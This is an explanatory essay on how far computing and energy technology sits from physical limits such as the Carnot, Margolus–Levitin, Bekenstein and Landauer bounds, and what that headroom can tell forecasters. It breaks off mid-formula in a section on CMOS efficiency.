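# How far current technology is from physical limits, and what the distance can tell a forecaster

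## What it means to be far from a physical limit

A physical limit is a bound that the laws of nature place on what any machine can do. For example, no signal can travel faster than light, and no engine can turn all of its heat into work. Some machines already run close to their physical limits, but many others, including computer chips, run far from them. Forecasters treat this distance as evidence about the future because, if the laws of physics allow a machine a million times better than today's, someone may eventually build it.

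The distance between a technology and its physical limit is usually called headroom, the ratio of what the limit allows to what present technology achieves. Because these ratios can be enormous, people count them in orders of magnitude. Each order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so six are a factor of a million. When less is better, as with the energy a calculation uses, people divide present use by the least possible use instead, so that more headroom always means a bigger number.

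Energy is the capacity to do work, and lifting an apple by a metre takes about one joule. Power is energy per second, and one watt is one joule per second. A bit is the smallest unit of information, a single choice between 0 and 1. An arithmetic operation is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. It is called a FLOP when the numbers have a floating decimal point, and FLOP per joule measures how much arithmetic a chip does for the energy it uses.

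### Where a limit comes from

Limits differ in how long they last. In *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* (2014), Igor Markov sorted the known limits on computing into five levels, a grouping he took from earlier work on chip design.

| Level | Source of the limit | Examples in computing |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamental | Laws of physics and mathematics | The speed of light; the Landauer limit, which is the least heat released when one bit is erased |
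| Material | Properties of a substance | The spacing between atoms; how well a metal conducts |
| Device | A single component | Current leaking through an insulating layer a few atoms thick |
| Circuit | Many components wired together | Delay in the wires; removal of heat; the share of chips without defects |
| System and software | The whole machine and its programs | Keeping the parts in step; cost; work that will not split among processors |

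A limit in the top row applies to any machine, provided physicists have the law right, while limits in the lower rows apply only to machines that keep the same material or design. For example, manufacturers kept thinning the insulating layer inside transistors, the tiny switches on a chip, until it was a few atoms thick and current began to leak through. They then changed the transistor's shape, standing part of it up as a fin with a thicker insulator around it, and continued to make transistors smaller.

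Even a top-row limit rests on assumptions, and engineers sometimes get past it by dropping one. Chipmakers print circuits with light, and a lens cannot focus light to a spot much smaller than half its wavelength. With the best lenses and a common laser of 193 nanometres (billionths of a metre), the smallest spot is about 69 nanometres wide. Markov points out that, by this reckoning, the laser should have failed at features of 65 nanometres. Chipmakers went on to use it for the generations they labelled 45, 22 and 14 nanometres, though such labels match real dimensions only loosely. They distorted the stencil in advance so that the blurred image had the right shape. Diffraction still limited the size of the spot, but the smallest spot did not set the smallest feature, as the reckoning had assumed.

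Forecasters have also overestimated progress. The industry consensus was once that processors of the 45-nanometre generation would run at 10 gigahertz, or ten billion cycles a second. They reached only 3 to 4 gigahertz, because faster chips would have produced too much heat in too small an area for ordinary cooling. Nothing in the top row of the table ruled out the higher speed.

### Loose limits and tight ones

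A physical limit is loose if it lies far beyond what any real device could reach, and tight if real devices can approach it. This difference can matter more to a forecast than anything else. Markov cites two limits calculated from basic physics, under which Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, could continue for another 150 or 600 years. At one doubling every two years, the transistor count would grow by about 23 or 90 orders of magnitude. The semiconductor industry's roadmap, which considered engineering and economic constraints, projected another 10 to 20 years, or growth by a factor of about 30 to 1,000. Markov dismisses the two physics limits as too loose to constrain any practical computer.

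A little algebra shows what looseness does to the argument. Let $L$ be the limit, $Y$ the present level and $B$ the best that any real device could ever do. Then

$$\frac{L}{Y}=\frac{L}{B}\times\frac{B}{Y}$$

The left-hand side is the headroom, which is easy to compute. The forecaster wants to know $B/Y$, the improvement that is achievable. $L/B$ measures how loose the limit is, and usually nobody knows it. Headroom is therefore an upper bound on future improvement, but a poor estimate of it unless the limit is tight.

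"Reasonably tight limits are rare," writes Markov, who singles out one on parallel computing. Processors that share a job have to exchange signals, and signals take time to travel. Fisher used this fact in 1988 to show that a job that takes one processor $T$ steps still takes roughly the cube root of $T$ steps on a flat chip, however many processors the chip holds. A job of a million steps can therefore be cut to about a hundred at best. Markov's review suggests that limits derived from first principles are permanent but tend to be loose, while limits on particular designs are closer to present practice but tend to be overcome.

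### The argument and its three conclusions

Written out in full, a headroom argument has four steps.

1. The laws of nature permit a capability X.
2. Present technology reaches only Y, well short of X.
3. Some search process can close part of the gap.
4. So a capability well beyond Y will exist.

The search process is whatever finds better designs, such as a profession of engineers, a market, natural selection or a population of AI systems. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) consider AI systems in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, which they call a rough research note. They estimate that energy efficiency could improve by about two orders of magnitude with the present kind of chip and about six with chips that approach the Landauer limit, so the choice of limit changes the answer by a factor of 10,000. They deliberately set human constraints aside, and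 add that diminishing returns or regulation could slow progress long before physics does.

Readers go wrong at step 4 because "will exist" can make three claims of very different strength: that nature permits X, that somebody will eventually reach X, or that somebody will reach it soon.

Establishing even the weakest of them requires showing that a machine stays within every physical limit at once. A design that breaks no law about speed or information may still melt. The most convincing support is an existence proof, something found in nature or already built that shows a level of performance is possible. Birds, for example, showed that flight was possible. Without an existence proof, the best tool is what the engineer Eric Drexler called theoretical applied science, which uses established laws and computer simulation to work out how a machine that nobody can yet build would behave. Bostrom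 (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, recommends this method but grants that it will not always give a clear yes or no.

People get this step wrong in both directions. The Foresight Institute's *Limits and Downsides*, a chapter from a popular book on nanotechnology, describes learned men who dismissed heavier-than-air flight because they confused "the limits of their technology with the limits of the possible". It also predicts that no one will ever make a cable twice as strong as diamond.

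Inferring that a technology will eventually be built because physics permits it requires a premise about how technology develops over time. Drexler's version, recorded in Edge's *Drexler's Law*, is "Physical technology evolves toward limits set by physical law." Bostrom's more careful version, the Technological Completion Conjecture, is that if scientific and technological development does not effectively cease, people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. He reasons that neglected routes get easier as instruments and general understanding improve, so a technology that once needed a huge programme may come to need only a small one. The order in which societies fund research therefore affects when they obtain capabilities more than which ones they eventually obtain.

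Bostrom also describes how the conjecture could fail. A capability might be physically possible but too hard to develop, however long people tried, or it might be within reach but never developed by anyone. Research might also stop, in which case the conjecture's condition would not be met. Even if the conjecture holds, it concerns only basic capabilities, so a civilisation could have cheap, abundant computing without its chips ever coming near the Landauer limit. It is plausible that technology will eventually provide broad abilities, but much less plausible that it will cover the last few orders of magnitude to a physical limit.

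To claim that an advance will come soon, a forecaster needs a premise about speed, which a physical limit does not supply. The forecaster has to say how fast the search process works, how quickly the problems get harder and who will pay. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who apply the headroom argument to superintelligence and rely on Richard Feynman's 1959 talk about miniaturisation, accept this. In *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, they write that physical possibility is "no proof that engineers will be able to do it", and they treat the time needed as a separate question with its own arguments. A claim about the distant future can even be safer than one about the near future. Bostrom illustrates this with a traveller whose position after one hour is hard to guess, but who will certainly have finished the journey after five.

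### A small gap: the gas power station

Some technologies have very little headroom. Gas-fired power stations are a good case, because engineers know both the limit and the record well.

A heat engine takes in heat at a high temperature, turns part of it into work and gives up the rest at a low temperature. Sadi Carnot showed in 1824 that no engine can beat a ceiling which depends on the two temperatures alone. In modern form,

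$$\eta_{\max}=1-\frac{T_{\text{cold}}}{T_{\text{hot}}}$$

where $\eta_{\max}$ is the greatest share of the heat that can become work, and the temperatures are in kelvin (degrees Celsius plus 273). The reason lies in entropy, a quantity that heat carries with it and that no machine can destroy. An amount of heat $Q$ entering at $T_{\text{hot}}$ brings in entropy $Q/T_{\text{hot}}$. The engine has to push at least that much entropy out at the cold end, and doing so costs it heat equal to $Q\,T_{\text{cold}}/T_{\text{hot}}$. Only the remainder can become work.

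The most efficient gas-fired power stations run two engines in a row. A gas turbine burns the fuel, and its hot exhaust then boils water for a steam turbine. Guinness World Records' *Most efficient combined cycle power plant* gives the record to Keadby 2 in Lincolnshire, England, at 64.18%, verified in May 2024. According to the trade magazine Modern Power Systems, outside companies evaluated the test results after correction to standard conditions, which put the surrounding air at 15 °C, or 288 kelvin. Gülen (2021), in *Gas Turbines*, a slide lecture by an engineer at the construction firm Bechtel, lists the hot-end temperature for this class of turbine as 1,650 °C or slightly more, about 1,923 kelvin. Carnot's formula gives a maximum efficiency of 1 − 288/1,923, or 85%. Dividing 85 by 64.18 gives a headroom of 1.32, roughly an eighth of an order of magnitude.

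A tighter limit shrinks it further. Carnot's ideal engine takes in all of its heat at the top temperature, and a gas turbine cannot. It first compresses air, which warms the air to about 440 °C, and then burns fuel in it, so the heat enters all the way up from 440 to 1,650 °C. For an ideal plant of this type, an average takes the place of $T_{\text{hot}}$:

$$\bar T=\frac{T_3-T_2}{\ln(T_3/T_2)}$$

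with $T_2$ the temperature after compression and $T_3$ the temperature after burning. At the 24-fold compression typical of the class, and with air treated as a simple ideal gas, the average comes to about 1,220 kelvin. The ceiling drops to 76% and the headroom to 1.19. By this yardstick Keadby 2 achieves about 0.84 of the possible. The best plants of the mid-2010s stood at about 0.82, according to Gülen, in *A Revised Outlook on the Future Prospects for Gas Turbine Development*.

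For the gas turbine on its own, Gülen's figures also give the looseness of the limit, which is usually unknown. An ideal turbine with 22-fold compression would be 58.7% efficient. Burning fuel unavoidably wastes some of that, so a turbine with no other losses would reach 53.4%. The real turbine in his example reaches 41.4%. The headroom is a factor of 1.42. Looseness accounts for a factor of 1.10 of this, so better engineering could raise efficiency by a factor of at most 1.29.

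The record efficiency has risen by only about three and a half points since 2011, when a plant at Irsching in Germany reached 60.75%. Slow progress is what one would expect this close to the limit. Gülen thinks that reaching 70% would need a different cycle, probably one that burns the fuel in a fixed volume so that the pressure rises. Even 70% would be only a 9% improvement on today's record. No heat engine working between these temperatures can produce 50% more electricity from the same heat than today's best, no matter who or what designs it. This limit doesn't apply to fuel cells, because they make current directly from a chemical reaction.

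### The order of work

The size of the gap can depend on which quantity is measured, so anyone making or judging a headroom argument does best to identify the quantity first. Keadby 2 wastes 36% of its heat, while Carnot's engine would waste 15%. The plant is therefore a factor of 2.4 from Carnot's limit in wasted heat, but a factor of 1.32 in electricity produced. The smaller factor is the relevant one for forecasting electricity supply.

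Next, the forecaster finds the tightest limit that applies and lists its assumptions. The forecaster then has to choose which machines represent current technology and measure their performance. Gülen puts the efficiency of the best gas plants in everyday service at around 57% and that of the American gas fleet as a whole at barely 47%, so part of the gap between the fleet and the limit could be closed with machines that engineers already know how to build. The forecaster can then calculate the ratio between current performance and the limit. The last step is to test the inference by settling which of the three conclusions the argument is meant to support, finding evidence for the extra premise, and comparing the result with what living things already do and with how earlier forecasts of the same kind turned out.

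## Finding the limits on computing speed and memory

Physical laws limit how many operations any computer can perform each second, how many bits it can hold, and how fast its parts can exchange signals. A forecast about computers can start from these limits, which follow from the speed of light $c$; Boltzmann's constant $k$, which relates temperature to energy; and Planck's constant $h$, which sets the scale of quantum effects. Physicists often write $\hbar$ for $h/2\pi$.

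### Energy limits speed

To perform an operation, a computer has to change from one state into another that a measurement could reliably distinguish from the first. Physicists call two such states orthogonal. Margolus and Levitin (1998), in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution*, proved that the change takes a minimum time $\tau$, which depends only on the system's average energy $E$, counted from the lowest energy it can have:

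$$\tau\ge\frac{h}{4E}=\frac{\pi\hbar}{2E}$$

The proof is short. A quantum state is a combination of energy levels. Each level $E_n$ has a weight $p_n$, the chance that a measurement would find it, and a phase that turns like the hand of a clock, $E_n/h$ times a second. The overlap between the state at the start and the state at time $t$ is the weighted average of all the hands:

$$S(t)=\sum_n p_n\,e^{-iE_nt/\hbar}$$

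The two states are orthogonal when the hands cancel and $S$ is zero. Margolus and Levitin used the inequality $\cos x\ge 1-\frac{2}{\pi}(x+\sin x)$, which is true for every $x$ from zero upwards. Applying it to each hand and taking the average gives

$$\mathrm{Re}\,S\ \ge\ 1-\frac{4Et}{h}+\frac{2}{\pi}\,\mathrm{Im}\,S$$

When the hands cancel, the real and imaginary parts are both zero, so $4Et/h$ must be at least 1. A system with two equally weighted levels, at energies 0 and $2E$, reaches this limit. The hand for the level at energy 0 stands still, while the other makes half a turn in time $h/4E$ and cancels the first.

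A system can therefore flip between two states at most $4E/h$, or $2E/\pi\hbar$, times a second, which is about 6 × 10³³ times a second per joule. The maximum is half that if it has to run through a long series of different states. Dividing the energy among many processors doesn't raise the total rate, because each one slows down in proportion.

Hans-Joachim Bremermann had proposed a similar figure in 1962. His limit was $mc^2/h$, or about 1.4 × 10⁵⁰ bits a second per kilogram, exactly a quarter of what the formula above gives for the same energy. The figure has held up better than his argument for it. He started from Claude Shannon's formula for the capacity of a noisy communication channel, which depends on the available range of frequencies and the signal-to-noise ratio. He let the signal's energy set the highest frequency and equated the noise with the uncertainty in energy that quantum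 mechanics requires of a brief signal. Critics objected that Shannon's formula is classical and cannot simply yield a quantum result, and that the step from noise to energy uncertainty is obscure (*Quantum Limitations on the Storage and Transmission of Information*). The physicist Jacob Bekenstein questioned that step early on, according to the review *Quantum speed limits* (2017).

A processor that works strictly one step at a time may face a further speed limit, regardless of its mass. *Bremermann's Limit and cGh-physics* (2009) puts this limit at about 10⁴³ bits a second, because a faster processor would need steps shorter than the Planck time, below which present theories of space and time stop working. The limit does not apply to a machine that spreads its operations over many bits.

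Later work has mostly sharpened the Margolus–Levitin theorem. An older bound has the same form but uses the spread in a system's energy instead of the average. Levitin and Toffoli (2009) combined the two bounds in *The fundamental limit on the rate of quantum dynamics*. *Systems that saturate the Margolus-Levitin quantum speed limit* (2025) identifies every system that can reach the limit exactly. A state that includes a random mixture of all the system's possible states never reaches it, so noise reduces speed even in principle. *A Margolus-Levitin speed limit for observables* (2026) extends the theorem from whole states to the average results of measurements.

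### Entropy limits memory

A memory of $m$ bits has $2^m$ possible states, so a system with $W$ distinguishable states can hold $\log_2 W$ bits. Entropy, the quantity that limits heat engines, also depends on the number of states: $S=k\ln W$. Dividing the greatest entropy a system could have by $k\ln 2$ therefore gives the number of bits it could store.

In 1981 Bekenstein proposed a maximum for anything with total energy $E$ that fits inside a sphere of radius $R$:

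$$S\le\frac{2\pi kER}{\hbar c}$$

He derived the formula by considering black holes, whose entropy grows with the energy they absorb. When an object falls into a black hole, the object's entropy disappears from view, and the hole's entropy must rise by at least as much or the total would fall. *Why Do We Want a Theory of Quantum Gravity?* (2025) describes the difficult case, in which someone lowers a box of radiation slowly towards the hole and uses its weight to drive an engine. The engine extracts energy from the box but no entropy, so the hole receives less energy and gains less entropy. However, the box's radius $R$ limits how close it can get to the hole, so the hole always gains some energy, in proportion to $E$ times $R$. The resulting gain in entropy is the right-hand side of the formula, and the box cannot have contained more entropy than that.

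Physicists have tried hard to find exceptions to the bound. Don Page imagined a sphere divided into $n$ nested metal shells, with a single particle of light in one of them. Adding shells gives the light more places to be, which raises its entropy without changing its energy. Bekenstein, in *How does the entropy/information bound work?*, replied that Page had left out the energy of the shells. Metal reflects light only if it contains enough charged particles, and those particles have mass. When their energy is included, the entropy the bound allows grows at least as fast as $n^4$, while the entropy of the light grows only as the logarithm of $n$.

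The bound no longer depends on black holes. Horacio Casini found a precise version that follows from how hard it is to distinguish a region containing matter from the same region when empty. According to *Relative Entropy and Holography* (2013), this version requires only quantum mechanics and special relativity. Whether the bound holds can depend on the kind of information. In *What exactly does Bekenstein bound?* (2023), Hayden and Wang studied a sender who could act anywhere in space and a receiver confined to part of it. Ordinary bits and quantum bits (qubits) obeyed the bound, but a weaker quantum resource called the zero-bit did not. The zero-bit obeyed it once the sender was confined too, as is natural for a memory that a computer both writes and reads. Some theories of gravity alter the formula for a black hole's entropy. *Do Black Holes With Generalized Entropy Violate Bekenstein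 Bound?* (2025) argues that even in those theories entropy stays below some multiple of $E$ times $R$, though the multiple may not be $2\pi$.

### Signals take time to cross

A signal travelling at the speed of light takes a third of a nanosecond to cross a machine ten centimetres wide. This limit already constrains present computers. Markov points out that each cycle of a processor running at five billion cycles a second lasts 0.2 nanoseconds, in which light travels about six centimetres, not much more than the width of a chip. Signals in real wires are slower and cannot cross the whole chip in one cycle. Chips are therefore close to the limit on signals, though they remain far from the limits on energy and entropy.

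### The ultimate laptop

Seth Lloyd (2000), in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, applied these limits to a computer with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre. By Einstein's formula, a kilogram has an energy of $mc^2$, or 9 × 10¹⁶ joules. If all of that energy went into computing, the machine could perform 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second.

Lloyd calculated the memory limit from the entropy of a litre of pure radiation with the same energy, which comes to about 2 × 10³¹ bits. Bekenstein's formula allows 1.6 × 10⁴² bits for a one-litre sphere. This is eleven orders of magnitude higher because Bekenstein's bound applies to any contents, whereas Lloyd assumed radiation. Lloyd's figure is fairly robust, since having 10,000 times as many kinds of low-mass particle would increase the memory only tenfold.

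Each bit could flip about 10¹⁹ times a second, or about ten billion times while a signal crossed the machine, so the parts would have to work largely on their own. Squeezing the kilogram into a smaller space would shorten the delay but leave room for fewer bits. Squeezed far enough, it would become a black hole with about 4 × 10¹⁶ bits, exactly what Bekenstein's formula gives for that size. The hole would evaporate in about 10⁻¹⁹ seconds, after at most 10³² operations. Reilly and Lloyd (2025), in *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers*, doubt that anyone could program one. By their formula, a one-kilogram hole could tolerate roughly one error in 10¹⁵ operations before errors filled its memory.

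Even the uncompressed laptop would have to convert all of its matter into radiation, at about 590 million kelvin, to use all of its energy. Lloyd compares the result to a thermonuclear explosion and notes that "packaging issues alone" make such a computer unlikely.

The other difficulty is correcting errors. A computer corrects an error by pushing the unwanted information out into its surroundings, and the laptop could do so only by radiating it away. Lloyd calculates that its surface could radiate this information fast enough only if fewer than one operation in ten billion went wrong. Even then, the laptop would radiate 4 × 10²⁶ watts, slightly more than the Sun, and would need the same power as input. At that rate, it would use up the energy of its own mass in less than a nanosecond.

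Nevertheless, the Margolus–Levitin limit itself is tight. Lloyd points out that small quantum computers already flip their bits as fast as it allows for the tiny energy of the interaction that flips them. The limit becomes loose when $mc^2$ is used as the energy, since nearly all of that energy is in the mass of the particles and does no computing.

### A kilogram of ordinary matter

Lloyd also estimated the limits for a machine that stays solid. A kilogram of ordinary matter contains about 10²⁵ atoms. Suppose each atom stores one bit, as atoms already do in some quantum computers, and the electrical forces between nuclei and electrons perform the operations. Lloyd puts the maximum at about 10¹⁵ operations per bit per second, which gives 10⁴⁰ operations per second for the whole kilogram.

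The figure of 10¹⁵ follows from the Margolus–Levitin formula and the energy of a chemical bond. Flipping a bit that fast takes 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules, which is about the energy of one bond. For 10²⁵ atoms the total is 1.7 million joules, compared with 9 × 10¹⁶ joules for the ultimate laptop. The limit for ordinary matter is nearly eleven orders of magnitude lower because the estimate uses chemical energy instead of the full energy of the mass.

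Comparing either figure with a present AI chip requires counting the chip's logical operations, such as combining two bits into one. Reilly and Lloyd give about 10⁻¹⁶ joules for each such operation in a transistor of the 5-nanometre generation. If a chip and its circuit board together weigh about one kilogram and draw about one kilowatt, they can perform at most about 10¹⁹ logical operations a second. This roughly fits the chips' arithmetic speed of a few times 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers, since multiplying two such numbers takes a thousand or more logical operations.

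| One kilogram of | Logical operations per second | Headroom over a present AI chip |
|---|---|---|
| Matter turned entirely into radiation (the ultimate laptop) | 5 × 10⁵⁰ | 5 × 10³¹ |
| Ordinary matter with one bit per atom | 10⁴⁰ | 10²¹ |
| A present AI chip with its board | 10¹⁹ | 1 |

Including the mass of the power supply and cooling equipment would change the headroom by perhaps a factor of ten or twenty, which hardly matters here. Dividing Lloyd's figures by the chip's arithmetic speed would be a worse mistake, because it compares two different kinds of operation and inflates the headroom at least a thousandfold.

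Another comparison counts only the energy that a transistor actually uses. With 10⁻¹⁶ joules, the Margolus–Levitin limit allows a flip in 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁸ seconds. A clock cycle at five billion cycles a second lasts about 100 million times longer, so by this measure speed could increase by eight orders of magnitude, rather than 21 or 32.

The figure of 10⁴⁰ is still very optimistic. If every operation erased a bit, the Landauer limit would require the one-kilogram machine to release 3 × 10¹⁹ watts of heat. The machine would therefore need reversible computing, which erases nothing, but it would still have to erase its errors. At one error in ten billion operations, erasing them would release at least three billion watts, the output of several large power stations, and no solid kilogram could survive that. Moving data in and out would also be slow. At Lloyd's example rate of 10¹² bits a second,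 reading the whole memory once would take about 300,000 years.

### Possible ways around the speed limit

The most serious challenge to the energy limit concerns how the theorem behind it is applied to computing, not the theorem itself. Margolus and Levitin proved that a system's energy limits how fast it can pass through orthogonal states. Lloyd and many others assumed that each operation requires a new orthogonal state. Jordan (2017) showed in *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy* that this assumption is false.

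Jordan's design gives a quantum computer an internal clock that records which step it has reached. The clock is spread over many steps at once, like a long wave that slides forward as the computation runs. When the wave moves by one step, every part of it advances by one operation, but it still overlaps almost completely with its earlier position. The machine reaches an orthogonal state only when the wave has moved by its own length. Blank steps before and after the program let the wave start before the first real operation and finish after the last. The whole computation passes through about three orthogonal states, however many operations it contains, so the number of operations for a given energy has no upper limit.

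If the forces between the parts of Jordan's machine keep a fixed strength, the energy falls as programs get longer, but the speed does not grow without limit. Jordan leaves open whether such a machine could withstand noise. He thinks unlimited speed is unlikely and suggests deriving a limit instead from how densely bits can be packed and how fast signals can travel. An operation on two neighbouring bits must then take at least as long as a signal takes to travel between them. With 10²⁵ atoms in a litre, neighbours are about half a nanometre apart, and light covers that distance in 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁸ seconds. The ceiling for a kilogram of ordinary matter is then just under 10⁴³ operations a second, about three orders of magnitude above Lloyd's estimate, so dropping the energy argument weakens a forecaster's limit much less than one might expect.

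*Computing with a single qubit faster than the computation quantum speed limit* (Sinitsyn, 2017) gives a smaller example of the same loophole. A single qubit can solve a certain problem faster than the energy limit allows for classical bits, because it can use non-orthogonal states.

Relativity seems to offer another way round. A traveller who accelerates away and returns ages less than people who stay behind, so a user could start a long computation, take a short trip and come back to the answer. In some solutions of Einstein's equations, the computer even gets an infinite time to run before the user collects the result. Borsten and Kim (2026), in *Limits to Computational Acceleration Imposed by Quantum Field Theory and Quantum Gravity*, show that quantum effects prevent this. To an accelerating traveller, empty space glows with heat, and the glow gets hotter as the acceleration increases.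 If the traveller can survive a temperature $T$ for a time $\tau$ on their own clock, the speed-up $\alpha$ obeys

$$\ln\alpha\le\frac{\pi kT\tau}{\hbar}$$

The result rules out infinite speed-ups but almost nothing else. At room temperature, it allows the speed-up to grow by a factor of $e$, about 2.7, some 10¹⁴ times every second. Growth that fast would subject the traveller to nearly 10²² times the Earth's gravity.

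### Choosing a limit

The ultimate laptop's limit assumes little beyond quantum mechanics and relativity, so a forecaster can use it with great confidence. But because it assumes so little, it also applies to stars, explosions and black holes. It has to be high enough for all of them, so it gives very little information about real machines.

The ordinary-matter estimate is lower because it assumes that the computer stays solid. Requiring the computer to shed its heat, or to be made of transistors, would lower the limit much further. Each added assumption makes the limit more informative but also easier to get around, as chipmakers got around the supposed limit on feature size. A forecaster should therefore use the tightest limit whose assumptions the forecast already makes. Someone predicting the performance of silicon chips has already assumed solid matter and ordinary cooling, so they have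 no reason to quote 10⁵⁰. Lloyd's figures can support little more than the qualitative point that any physical system has finite memory and speed, and *Photons = Tokens* (2026), a paper on the physics and economics of AI, cites them only for that point.

The loosest limits are most useful for showing that something cannot happen. Suppose someone tries to break a code by testing every possible key. A computer with the mass of the Earth, running at Bremermann's limit, could perform about 8 × 10⁷⁴ operations a second. Even if each key took only one operation, testing every 512-bit key would take more than 10⁷¹ years, and no improvement in hardware could change that. Testing every 256-bit key would take less than three minutes, so the limit doesn't show that a 256-bit key is safe, although no real computer could come close to testing them all. The result for 512-bit keys also depends on the search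 method, because a quantum search needs only about the square root as many steps.

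## Measuring how far chips are from the least energy a computation needs

Today's computer chips discard information at almost every step. For example, when a gate combines two bits into one, the original two can't be recovered from the result. Discarding information releases a minimum amount of heat, called the Landauer limit, which is the usual benchmark for the energy efficiency of computing. But estimates of how far chips are from "the limit" range from a factor of ten to a factor of several million, because they use different limits.

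### Why erasing a bit releases heat

In *Irreversibility and Heat Generation in the Computing Process* (1961), the IBM physicist Rolf Landauer imagined a memory made of one particle that can sit in either of two hollows separated by a ridge. The left hollow stands for 0 and the right one for 1. Resetting the memory means making the particle end up on the right, wherever it started. Someone who knows the particle is on the left can push it over the ridge and recover all the energy of the push by slowing it down on the far side. If they know it is already on the right, they can leave it alone. Neither procedure uses up any energy, but a computer has to reset its bits without looking at them first, so it can't choose between the two.

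Without friction, no single push can bring the particle to the same resting place from both starting positions. The laws of mechanics work equally well in reverse, so the reversed push would have to take a particle from that resting place to two different destinations, and mechanics allows only one. With friction the reset is easy, because a strong push sends the particle to the right from either side and friction brings it to rest there, turning its energy into heat.

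Entropy gives the amount. A memory that is equally likely to hold 0 or 1 has two possible states and an entropy of $k\ln 2$. After the reset it has one possible state and no entropy. By the second law of thermodynamics, total entropy cannot fall, so the surroundings must gain at least $k\ln 2$, and at temperature $T$ this takes an amount of heat

$$Q\ge kT\ln 2$$

At 300 kelvin the limit is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per erasure, so one joule is enough for at most 3.5 × 10²⁰ erasures. Cooling the chip doesn't reduce the total energy needed. The computer engineer Michael Frank points out in *Approaching the Physical Limits of Computing* that a colder chip releases less heat per erasure, but the refrigerator still has to move the same entropy into the warm surroundings, so the total energy depends on their temperature.

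Some philosophers of physics object that Landauer's principle adds nothing to the second law. Bennett (2003), in *Notes on Landauer's principle, reversible computation, and Maxwell's Demon*, agrees that it in a sense restates that law, but finds the restatement useful. He also distinguishes erasing random bits from erasing bits that earlier steps of the calculation already determine. Erasing a random bit moves its entropy into the surroundings. A determined bit has no entropy to lose, but a circuit that resets it without using the earlier results releases the same heat anyway. Most bits inside a working computer are determined by earlier steps, so much of the heat is avoidable in principle.

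### Measuring the heat of one erasure

For fifty years nobody could test the limit, because the heat from a single erasure is too small to measure directly. Physicists eventually tracked a particle instead and calculated the heat from its path and the forces on it. *Information and thermodynamics* (Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto, 2015) describes in full the first such test, from 2012. The memory was a glass bead two micrometres wide, in water. A laser beam jumped between two points ten thousand times a second, creating two traps, either of which could hold the bead. To erase the bit, the experimenters dimmed the laser until thermal jostling could carry the bead across, moved the water so that it dragged the bead towards one trap, and brightened the laser again.

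The more slowly they did this, the less heat the bead released. The excess over the limit was inversely proportional to the duration, and extrapolating to an infinitely slow erasure gave 0.72 $kT$, compared with a predicted 0.69 $kT$. About one run in twenty left the bead in the wrong trap, and the 0.72 $kT$ figure excludes those runs.

Jun, Gavrilov and Bechhoefer (2014), in *High-precision test of Landauer's principle in a feedback trap*, used a higher barrier to make the erasure complete. A camera located a fluorescent particle every ten milliseconds, and electrodes then pushed it as a pair of traps would have. Erasure took 0.71 ± 0.03 $kT$ of work. In a control experiment, they lowered and raised the barrier in the same way but did not steer the particle, so it could end up on either side and the memory lost no information. This took 0.05 ± 0.03 $kT$. The two procedures differ in little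 except the erasure, so the comparison is very good evidence for the principle.

In *Experimental test of Landauer's principle in single-bit operations on nanomagnetic memory bits* (2016), Hong, Lambson and Dhuey tested magnetic bits, which are closer to real computer memory, and found that erasing one took about 4.2 × 10⁻²¹ joules, 44% above the limit. *Single-atom demonstration of quantum Landauer principle* (2018) reports that the principle also holds for a single trapped ion, with some modification for quantum effects.

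Barros, Whitelam and colleagues (2026), in *Work as a function of protocol duration for the efficient erasure*, studied how the energy needed to erase a bit depends on speed, using a tiny vibrating lever as the memory. Slow erasures, lasting about a fifth of a second, match the limit to within 1%. By the formula they fitted, an erasure in nine milliseconds takes about 1.6 times the limit. If the erasure is faster than the lever can shed its heat, the lever warms up, and even an ideal procedure needs at least $kT$ instead of 0.69 $kT$.

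In *Fooling the Landauer bound with a demon biased thermal bath*, Dago and Bellon (2026) report erasing a bit with 0.78 of the energy set by the Landauer limit, by slightly delaying the feedback that held their lever in place. They explain that the limit still holds, because the feedback circuit stores which side the lever came from. Their measurement leaves out the energy needed to erase that memory.

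*Information-thermodynamics link revisited* (2019) makes the more general complaint that experimenters count the energy of the particle but leave out the energy they spend reshaping the traps, which is at least several $kT$ per erasure. Jun and colleagues did deliberately leave out their computer, camera and lamp. The complaint doesn't undermine the limit as a minimum, since counting more energy only raises the total. But the experiments don't show that a complete machine, including whatever controls its bits, could come close to the limit.

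### Why a reliable switch costs more

A working bit also has to survive thermal noise. The chance that random thermal motion supplies an energy $E$ is roughly $e^{-E/kT}$, so if a signal is to fail only once in $r$ times, it needs an energy of

$$E= kT\ln r$$

For one failure in 10¹⁷, this is 39 $kT$, or 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules, which is 56 times the Landauer limit. Frank takes about 40 $kT$ as the practical minimum for a signal. An AI chip can perform about 10¹⁹ logical operations a second, so one failure in 10¹⁷ would still mean about a hundred errors a second, but making errors a hundred million times rarer takes only another 18 $kT$.

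The Landauer limit applies to energy that turns into heat, whereas the 40 $kT$ is energy in the signal. A chip that could recover its signals' energy would not have to lose all of it. Ordinary CMOS chips do lose it, because they clear a 1 by connecting the wire to ground. They also use many electrons per signal, and each electron must be held back by a barrier of roughly 40 $kT$, or it will leak across a transistor that is supposed to be off.

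Frank and Edwards (2023) conclude in *Limits of CMOS and Prospects for Adiabatic/Reversible CMOS*, a set of slides from Sandia National Laboratories, that conventional CMOS is only about a factor of ten from its limit. The industry's roadmap to 2037 includes a twofold reduction in energy per signal, and perhaps another factor of four remains before thermal noise makes the transistors unreliable, for a total of eight. Frank and Edwards also estimate that a complete logic gate uses 30 to 40 times as much energy as its bare transistors, because it has to charge wires and drive other gates. On the roadmap, the energy of a typical logic signal stops falling at around 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ joules, which is about 70,000 times the Landauer limit.

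### A ceiling for CMOS chips

Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated how efficient chips could become if engineers improved everything about them but kept the basic technology. They excluded reversible computing, analogue computing and chips that calculate inside their memory. They considered 4-bit numbers, which need the least energy per operation, and counted two main costs, switching transistors and charging wires:

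$$E=Q_S N_T+C_L L N V^2$$

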